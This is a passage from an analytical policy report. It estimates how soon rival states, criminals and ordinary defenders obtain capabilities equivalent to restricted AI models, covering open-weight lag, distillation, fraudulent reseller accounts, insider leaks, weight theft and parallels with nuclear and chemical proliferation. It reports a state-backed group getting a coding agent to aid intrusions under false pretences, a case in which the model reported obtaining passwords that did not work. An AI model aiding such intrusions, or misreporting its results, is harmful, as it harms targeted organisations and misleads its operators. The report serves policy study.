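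Part of the spread in the table comes from how catching up is defined. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous because a model that is very probably worse can still count as level. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six.

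The stricter figure also fits the rest of Epoch's data better. The average gap in the same months was 8 points on Epoch's index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. "About four months" fairly reports Epoch's headline figure, but it is close to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

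UK AISI and CAISI measure how far behind a model is at release, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber tasks in June, so anyone still relying on it in August was about six months behind. Epoch's daily average includes this growth, so long gaps between releases raise it.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's general estimate rose slightly, from three months to four, while UK AISI's fell from the 6–10 months it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

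The longest recent figure, a possible gap of up to nine months, is a projection. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave it in late November 2026, citing tighter US chip controls and measures against distillation. The article gave no method for the number and presented Barry's cyber estimate as a gap in general intelligence. The evidence for delays is better than the evidence for the nine-month figure. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Z.ai's next flagship may slip into 2027. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects that its usual six months between major releases could become twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing. If no other developer releases a comparable model in the meantime, each month of delay adds a month to the lag.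 A nine-month lag in 2027 is therefore plausible, and there have been similar lags before. CAISI measured eight months in spring 2026, and UK AISI measured up to ten in 2025.

### Turning months into capability

How much a lag in months matters depends on how fast the best models are improving. Epoch's index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so a lag of $L$ months corresponds to about $14L/12$ to $15L/12$ points. For scale, Epoch compares a gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released the following April.

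Another yardstick is the length of task that a model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. For software work this length doubles about every four months, according to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The frontier model's tasks are then longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/4}.$$

The last column below supposes that the frontier model can complete a task of 16 hours.

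| Lag | Points on Epoch's index | Factor in task length | Task the lagging model can complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | About 5 | 2 | 8 hours |
| 7 months | 8–9 | 3.4 | Just under 5 hours |
| 9 months | About 11 | 4.8 | Just over 3 hours |

A constant lag always means the same number of points on the index, but in task length it means a constant ratio, so the difference in hours keeps growing. A four-month lag meant a difference of half an hour when the best models could manage one-hour tasks, and means a difference of eight hours once they can manage sixteen-hour tasks. People may therefore describe the same lag as stable or widening, depending on which measure they use.

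CAISI's method gives a third conversion, into the odds of success. It uses a statistical model from exam marking, in which an AI model with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability $\sigma(\theta-\delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released at almost the same time, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

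All these conversions assume that the frontier advances steadily, but it does not always do so. UK AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from just before those jumps, and UK AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would make the same jumps as quickly.

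### Why access can widen while the leaders stay ahead

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave the standard explanation in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Chips get cheaper and training methods get better, so the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls. More actors can then afford to reach that level (the access effect). Every actor also gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect), and those who spend most reach new capabilities first.

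Suppose that training a model to a certain level of capability costs $100 million today and that the cost halves every year. After three years it costs $12.5 million, which a university consortium might be able to raise. By then, a company that still spends $100 million can train a better model, one that would have cost $800 million at the start and that the consortium cannot afford. The same fall in cost lets the consortium match today's frontier and the company move past it, so evidence of one effect is not evidence against the other.

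Which effect matters more depends on the use. If a task has a fixed difficulty, such as breaking into a server that nobody has updated since last year, a model that can do it now will still be able to do it later, so wider access matters more. In a contest between two sides that both use AI, such as Zuckerberg's courtroom, the side with the better model keeps its advantage however cheap the older model becomes.

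Later data show both effects. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. UK AISI's comparison of two models shows running costs falling. On short cyber tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Claude cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Over the same five months, the frontier moved on to Mythos Preview.

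Open weights strengthen the access effect beyond what the 2023 paper describes, because one developer pays for the training and everybody else can download the result. Followers also learn from the leaders. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, twice the lag they find. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months without this help from the leaders.

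### What distorts the estimates

Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and they may train their models on similar problems. On the tests that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, V4 Pro was eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another. Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench and GLM-5.2 scored 42%.

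Easy tests also hide the gap, because they can no longer show which model is better once every good model gets nearly everything right. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and Mythos Preview scored more than 99%.

Memorised answers are harder to correct for. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source programs, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined. Help Net Security adds that closed models do this too, so memorisation inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag is uncertain. UK AISI, by contrast, says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

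Percentages are the least useful way to express the gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the best Chinese and American models at around 3%, the lowest on record. On Epoch's index, the zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage difference between scores has no meaning. The best models stood near 159 in May, which makes a gap of 8 points about 5%, yet those 8 points represent more than six months of progress.

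Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the published one. Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and it notes that leading laboratories do not always release their best. If American developers held each model back for six extra months and Chinese releases continued on schedule, the lag between public releases would shrink by six months without anyone catching up. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. Either way, estimates based on public releases will be less reliable as developers keep more models to themselves, and the claim is about the actors with private access.

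A downloadable model may also be too expensive to run, as Kimi K3 is for a small hospital. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with data-centre processors. Small organisations can pay a hosting company instead, and UK AISI estimated that a long attack simulation with GLM-5.2 would cost $46. The barrier is therefore highest for users who need to keep their work on their own machines, such as a clinic with patient records or an offender who does not want a host to see the requests. On the Artificial Analysis index in late November, Fable 5.2 scored 65, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and leading models small enough that people can often run them at home scored 20. These scores rank the models but do not show how long the home-sized models lag behind closed ones. Measuring that would require the date when a closed model first reached 20 on the current version of the index.

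Finally, a model can match the leading models on one task and be far behind them on another. When Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, it beat Fable 5 at building the visible parts of websites, in rankings by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on results like these. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* put the model well behind the American leaders. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. When tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker likes. The leading models achieved this on about 20 of the flaws.

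For security, the average can matter less than the best attempt. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best publicly released models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into. But an attacker who can make ten attempts at a weakly defended network may need only one to work, so a model that is months behind on average may already be good enough for them.

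## Estimating how soon each excluded group obtains an equivalent

The third step of the test needs a separate date for each excluded group. A foreign intelligence service or a gang may not need to wait for a comparable open-weight model if it can get the capability another way. A hospital may still be waiting after such a model is released, because the hospital cannot run it. Each group's date depends on the routes open to it, what they cost, and whether the developer can later cut off access.

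### Building an equivalent

Training a comparable model from scratch is the most expensive route. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting model weights, gives training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both date from 2023, and frontier training has become more expensive since. The builder also needs data, training methods and people who have trained such models before. In practice, this limits the route to a few American and Chinese companies and the governments that can fund or direct them. No criminal group is publicly known to have trained a frontier model.

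China is the best guide to how long independent development takes. It has the talent and the money but much less compute than the United States, though estimates of the gap vary. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to 1. Just Security, citing a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, or about 5 to 1. The estimate that China would be about 13 months behind on compute alone is therefore uncertain, but it is a reasonable guess for the second-best-equipped country in the world, and nearly everyone else would take longer.

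### Smuggled chips and rented compute

A group needs chips to train a model and, in smaller numbers, to run one, though chips alone are not enough. The US uses export rules to try to keep the best chips out of China, but Chinese companies have found several ways around the shortage. According to 80,000 Hours, one smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. This year Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards just below the legal limits.

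Renting is a bigger source of computing power than either. The rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent them abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending that much training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model.

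Both channels have since narrowed. Malaysia began to require export permits after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting compute to Chinese entities, and that data centres in the region now had spare capacity. The spare capacity is consistent with the rules working, but it could also mean that operators built too much. The delay to Z.ai's next flagship is better evidence, since the company reportedly blames reduced access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips instead.

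Chip controls mainly affect training. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A gang that only wants to run someone else's model can rent the hardware like any other customer. The controls therefore slow it down mostly by delaying the open-weight models it would download.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer with less compute learn from a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Earlier in the month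 that Anthropic's paper was published, OpenAI had sent Congress a memo with a similar accusation against DeepSeek, according to TechInformed.

The accusations grew over the year. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million conversations between 22 April and 5 June (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). That averages about 640,000 a day. 80,000 Hours cites a later Anthropic figure of more than 151 million messages in three months.

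Nobody outside the companies can check these counts, and Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue for export controls, which would hurt its competitors. Even if the numbers are right, they do not show how much the copying helped. DeepSeek's share of the February total was under 1%, which suggests that its models are not mainly copies of Claude. The letter to the senators alleged that Alibaba sought some of Mythos Preview's abilities, but only Anthropic's selected partners could lawfully use that model at the time, so anyone copying through ordinary accounts would have been using the outputs of weaker models.

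The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models, as much as quadrupling China's chips would. Only AI developers can copy a model this way, because they need a capable model of their own to train and the compute to train it. If the developer later publishes the weights, criminals and hospitals get the copy at the same time. Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which affects what criminals can do with the copy more than when they get it.

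### Accounts through intermediaries or under false pretences

People who cannot or will not open an account in their own name can buy access from a reseller. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says resellers provide access there through networks of fraudulent accounts, one of which ran more than 20,000 at once. This network mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so some of its users were presumably ordinary people who wanted a chatbot. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers who also record their customers' requests and sell the logs. Those logs could contain evidence of a customer's crimes or a company's source code.

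This is the cheapest unlawful route and the easiest for an amateur, but it normally provides the version that any subscriber gets, with full safeguards. To get a version with fewer safeguards, a criminal would also have to deceive the people who vet applicants for a trusted-access programme.

The version of a model sold to subscribers can be enough for espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a commercial programming tool, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

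The case suggests that states do not always have something better of their own. A state-backed group, presumably with its own tools and specialists, chose a product that anybody could buy and got it to help under false pretences. But the model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also banned the accounts once it found them. An attacker who depends on a developer's servers can lose access mid-operation and leaves the developer a record of what it did.

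### Insiders and contractors

Anyone with legitimate access to a model can pass that access on, and more people can do so as more organisations get the model. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without authorisation since the day Anthropic announced it, about two weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) adds that the forum was a Discord chat and that the group got in partly because one member worked for a contractor. The group had used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

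Anthropic confirmed only part of this. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company said it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside vendors and had found no breach beyond that vendor's environment. As of December 2026, no outcome appears to have been published. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, classes the event as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any harm.

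If Bloomberg's account is right, the shortest wait for a restricted model in 2026 was zero days. The people who got access that quickly reportedly did so through a friend with a login, and were neither spies nor, as far as anyone knows, criminals. They could use the model but didn't obtain its weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off their access.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have access. If each one had, hypothetically, a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Project Glasswing's invitations grew from roughly 50 to 200 in two months. Most leaks would not reach a ransomware gang, but gangs can pay for access or threaten people to get it, which most hospitals would never consider.

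An insider may also not need to copy anything. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of the methods behind a model can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Knowing these methods is valuable to a rival developer but of little use to a gang, which doesn't train models.

### Stealing the weights

A developer cannot take back stolen weights. To run them, a thief needs hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture, though RAND says the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND identified 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, ranging from bribery to armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each would probably stop.

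| Level | Would probably stop | Would not reliably stop |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Professional hackers |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Cybercrime syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Those powers' top-priority operations |
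| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No stronger category defined |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for the claim about states and criminals. A developer at SL2 may lose its weights to a gang or to one angry employee. At SL3 it would probably stop both, which would largely prevent theft by organised crime, but a capable intelligence service could still steal the weights. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, points out that developers do not publish which level they have reached.

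SL5 is a long way from ordinary commercial practice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says only that SL5 could plausibly stop attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings designed for this purpose, with limited connectivity and fixed software. Those restrictions are a serious problem for a company that serves customers over the internet and updates its models every few weeks.

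There is little public evidence of theft. In 2024 RAND counted one known leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the best of its time. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Anyone could download both models online, so the leaks did not give criminals an advantage over everybody else. But a state that stole a frontier model would have every reason to keep quiet, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

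In a test in October 2026, researchers at a firm called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said that they had not reached source code or weights, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. The speed of the break-in is alarming, but the weights were evidently harder to reach from the office network, at least for a team that presumably stopped once it had shown it could get in.

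### Waiting for an open-weight release

The last route is to wait for another developer to publish a good enough model. This costs nothing, breaks no law and, on the measurements so far, usually takes four to eight months. US chip controls can slow the training of such models, but as Commey notes, they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

Groups start using a model at different times, even though its release date is the same for everyone. Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of access through the developer's servers, the publication of its weights, and the day a particular group has it working. For Kimi K3, the start of server access and the publication of the weights were eleven days apart. A small clinic has to find a hosting company, train somebody to use the model and, unlike an organised gang,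 satisfy a privacy officer, so it could take months longer to get the model working.

### Adding the routes together

Commey combines the routes by giving each one a rate. If route $j$ succeeds for group $i$ at a rate of $\lambda_{ij}$ per year, and the routes are independent, the group gets its substitute from whichever succeeds first. The rates then add:

$$\lambda_i=\sum_j \lambda_{ij},\qquad \text{average wait}=\frac{1}{\lambda_i},\qquad P(T_i\le t)=1-e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

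The last expression is the chance that the group has a substitute within $t$ years. The totals below are illustrative figures from the same paper, and the split between routes is invented.

| | Criminal group | Ordinary defender |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accounts through intermediaries | 0.25 | – |
| Theft or an insider | 0.10 | – |
| Successful application for trusted access | – | 0.10 |
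| Total rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance within six months | 38% | 30% |
| Chance within one year | 61% | 50% |

The criminals' advantage over the defenders is modest, at eight percentage points after six months. The table also shows that a developer gains little by closing a narrow route while wide ones stay open. Perfect protection against theft and insiders would cut the criminals' total to 0.85 and lengthen their average wait by about six weeks. Closing the account route instead would cut the total to 0.70, the same as the defenders', and lengthen the wait by four and a half months.

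Such a sum should include only complete routes to a model. Rented compute has no rate of its own because nobody gets a model from compute alone. When a group can pursue a route's requirements in parallel, the route takes as long as the slowest one; when they must happen in sequence, their times add up. Counting "chips" and "distillation" as separate routes would make a Chinese developer look faster than it is.

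### Testing the model

These rates are assumptions, and the limited evidence suggests they were too slow for 2026. GLM-5.3 could build working exploits four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whereas the assumed average wait was more than a year even for the criminals. One release is too little to estimate a rate from, but GLM-5.3 was available to both sides from the same day.

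A constant rate also describes most routes poorly. It roughly fits a contractor with a login, but not a laboratory that has to collect millions of answers and then train on them. The rates also depend on effort. One part of the model derives them from each group's choices, and in that part a group tries harder when access is worth more to it. Withholding a very valuable AI system could therefore speed up the search for substitutes, although it gives defenders the same incentive.

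The most problematic assumption is that the routes are independent. Under that assumption and the rates above, criminals get a substitute before defenders in 58% of cases, and defenders get one first in the other 42%. But the open-weight release in the table is a single event that serves both groups. If it arrives at random at the rate of 0.60, criminals are first in only 33% of cases and defenders in 10%, while both get it on the same day in the remaining 57%. Criminals still wait four and a half months less on average, but this average is a poor guide to individual cases, because there is usually no gap and occasionally a long one. Commey acknowledges that the model rules out shared events of this kind.

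Open-weight releases are also more regular than a random process would suggest. Suppose an adequate one arrives exactly seven months after the restricted model and the other rates stay the same. The criminals then have an 18% chance of getting access before the release, and the defenders have a 6% chance. The average wait falls to 6.3 months for the criminals and 6.8 months for the defenders, so the gap shrinks from four and a half months to about two weeks. If chip controls and defences against distillation delay the release to twelve months, the gap grows to about 1.3 months and both groups wait much longer.

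A slow start by defenders widens the gap more than any of this. If the model is released after seven months and criminals can use it at once, but defenders need three more months to get it working, the gap returns to more than three months. On these invented numbers, helping a clinic install a model it is already allowed to have would narrow the gap more than stopping every theft.

Unlike a law-abiding hospital, a gang will use theft, insiders and illicit accounts to get AI. Illicit accounts mostly provide a version that the hospital can buy openly, although a gang with a convincing story may get more out of it. To get the best AI well before ordinary defenders do, criminals would therefore need theft or insiders, and there is little public evidence that gangs have succeeded at either. States are in a much stronger position because they can use nearly every route at once.

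| Route | Rival states and their AI companies | Organised crime | Opportunistic offenders | Ordinary defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Only the few with enough compute | No public case | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Smuggled chips and rented compute | Widely used for training; renting in Asia became harder in 2026 | Can rent enough to run a model | Can rent a little | Can rent lawfully |
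| Distillation | Several Chinese developers, according to their American competitors | Benefits if the copier publishes weights | Same | Same |
| Accounts through intermediaries or false pretences | Used, as by GTG-1002 | Cheap, but normally with full safeguards | Cheap, but normally with full safeguards | Can subscribe lawfully where the developer sells access |
| Insiders and contractors | Can recruit, bribe or threaten | Can bribe or threaten; no public case | Only through a lucky contact | Unlawful |
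| Theft of weights | Possible against SL3 or below, and against SL4 for a top priority | Possible against SL2 or below | Unlikely even against SL1 | Unlawful |
| Trusted-access programme | At the discretion of the developer and its government | Only by deception | Very unlikely | Open to those who qualify |
| Open-weight release | From the day of release | From the day of release, with rented hardware | From the day of release, through a hosting company | Same day in principle, often later in practice |

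## Comparing with history: nuclear weapons and other controlled hardware

States have often tried to keep dangerous technologies to themselves, and the fourth step of the test is to examine how well they succeeded. For physical technologies, the results vary widely. Eighty-one years after the first nuclear test, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no criminal or terrorist group does. Accurate satellite positioning, which the US military once kept for itself and its allies, is now in almost every phone.

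| Technology | Main control | First holder | Later holders | Criminal or terrorist holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Secrecy, then a treaty with inspections from 1970 | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union 1949, Britain 1952, France 1960, China 1964, India 1974, Pakistan 1998, North Korea 2006; Israel (undeclared) since the 1960s; South Africa in the 1980s | None known |
| Sarin, a nerve agent | Export controls from 1985, ban on possession from 1997 | Germany, late 1930s | United States and Soviet Union in the Cold War, Iraq in the 1980s | Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–95 |
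| Biological weapons | Treaty ban from 1975 | Japan, 1930s (first large programme) | Britain and United States in the 1940s, Soviet Union until about 1992 | Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed; anthrax letters in the US, 2001 |
| Accurate satellite positioning | Deliberate errors in the civilian signal, 1990–2000 | US military | Everyone from May 2000; rival systems from Russia, the EU and China | Anyone with a receiver |
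| Large armed drones | Export restrictions from 1987 | United States, 2001 | Dozens of states | Groups that a state supplies, such as Hezbollah |
| Small drones | Very little before 2016 | Militaries | The public from about 2013 | Islamic State by 2016, Mexican cartels by 2017 |

Positioning and small drones are the only two with a large civilian market, and they are the two that reached everyone.

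### The states that tried to build the bomb

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly after four years. *Proliferation, Nuclear* (Wellerstein) lists seven more states that had tested a weapon by 2006. With the United States and Israel, that makes nine current holders. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. South Africa built a small arsenal and later dismantled it.

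More states have wanted nuclear weapons than have acquired them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored developing them, 17 that launched a weapons programme and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver.

The success rate has also fallen. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, finds that all seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, but only three of the ten begun between 1970 and 2010 did, with Iran's still undecided when he wrote. If the starting date made no difference, the chance that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes would be about 0.6%. Successful projects took about seven years on average before 1970 and about 17 afterwards, though the second average is less reliable because it comes from three countries that took 5, 18 and 29 years.

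Hymans blames political leaders who managed their scientists badly. Other explanations are hard to exclude. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the year at which he divides his data, and the early group included the most industrialised countries. He considers the treaty, alliances, military threats and money, and concludes that each explains something but that together they do not explain the trend. Whichever explanation is right, the later states did worse despite having more published science and better equipment to buy, so published knowledge alone evidently did not make the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable.

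### Scarce material and the Khan network

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either requires large-scale industry. The sociologist MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that the workforce building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford reached 45,000. With the partial exception of Israel, every programme up to the early 1990s had to make its own material. Such plants are hard to hide, and foreign governments can inspect, sabotage or bomb them. Hymans notes that even writers who expect nuclear terrorism usually admit that only states can produce the material, so terrorists would have to buy or steal it.

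But inspectors can lose track of the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iranian sites almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked them. The attacks were meant to keep Iran from building a bomb, but they also ended the monitoring that had shown where its enriched uranium was. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not locate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). A bomb needs about 90%. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September.

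Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, came closest to making nuclear technology an ordinary item of trade. According to Laufer's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he joined a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco in 1972. Two years later he had 16 days of unsupervised access to Urenco's more advanced centrifuge designs. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Dutch intelligence had begun watching him soon after he was hired, but American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that monitoring could continue.

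Khan later used the same suppliers to sell centrifuges abroad. Iran is thought to have received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995, and North Korea about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Libya ordered the parts for 10,000 centrifuges, about a million pieces, and received weapon blueprints. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities took a shipment for Libya off a German freighter, and Libya renounced its programme two months later.

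All of Khan's known customers were governments, and even a government could struggle to use what it had bought. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) reports that Libya spent at least $100 million but barely unpacked much of the equipment. Iran did far better and has developed at least ten centrifuge models since its first purchases. How much Khan contributed to this is still disputed, because a determined state might have managed without him.

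Governments have also helped each other acquire nuclear weapons, openly or in secret. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, treats this help as a separate cause of the weapons' spread and asks why states give it. The Soviet Union, for example, supplied China with a reactor and trained thousands of Chinese engineers, then broke a promise to hand over a prototype bomb.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

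In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) try to explain cases like Libya's unopened crates. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be put into documents or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. People acquire tacit knowledge by working with someone who has it or through long trial and error. They argue that bomb-making depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that, if a whole generation of designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented.

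Their first piece of evidence is that the original designers badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, and most of their difficulties were in practical engineering.

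Copying the American bomb was no quicker than developing it. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb, and Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, but it still took five years and ended up with a different design. Iraq bought much of its equipment from Western companies, but after some fifteen years of work it had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the programme in 1991. Its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

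The historian Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds that an American weapons laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people at that level. He also cites the second American laboratory, Livermore, whose first two tests failed although it had all of Los Alamos's documents. But Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials, which weakens the example.

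MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves report much of the evidence against their argument. Up to the time they wrote, each new nuclear state's first test seems to have succeeded, which is surprising if the missing skills were so hard to acquire. Nearly every programme was also making its own uranium or plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design work would have taken with the material already in hand. And the American designers who stressed the importance of judgement had an interest in doing so, because it was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests.

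In the 1960s, Livermore gave three young physicists with no weapons experience access to unclassified sources only and asked them for a credible bomb design. The title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates that they produced one. But they had neither the material nor the workshop to turn the design into a weapon. Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) warn in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that somebody willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

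Dennis's conclusion seems the most reasonable. A lack of know-how rarely stops a determined state, but it makes its programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. A group without a state's money or patience may never get past that early stage, even if it obtains the material.

### What money bought Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, resembled the criminals in the claim more closely than any of Khan's customers did. It was rich, determined and indifferent to the law. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a state.

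Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the sect set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament. The toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 the sect released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, and residents complained about the smell, but no people were hurt. Rosenau (2001) concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be much harder than many people had claimed.

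The sect's chemists did better, and on 20 March 1995 members released sarin in the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, studied the sect's chemical and biological programmes with a team that interviewed former members, some of them on death row. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes his explanation that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

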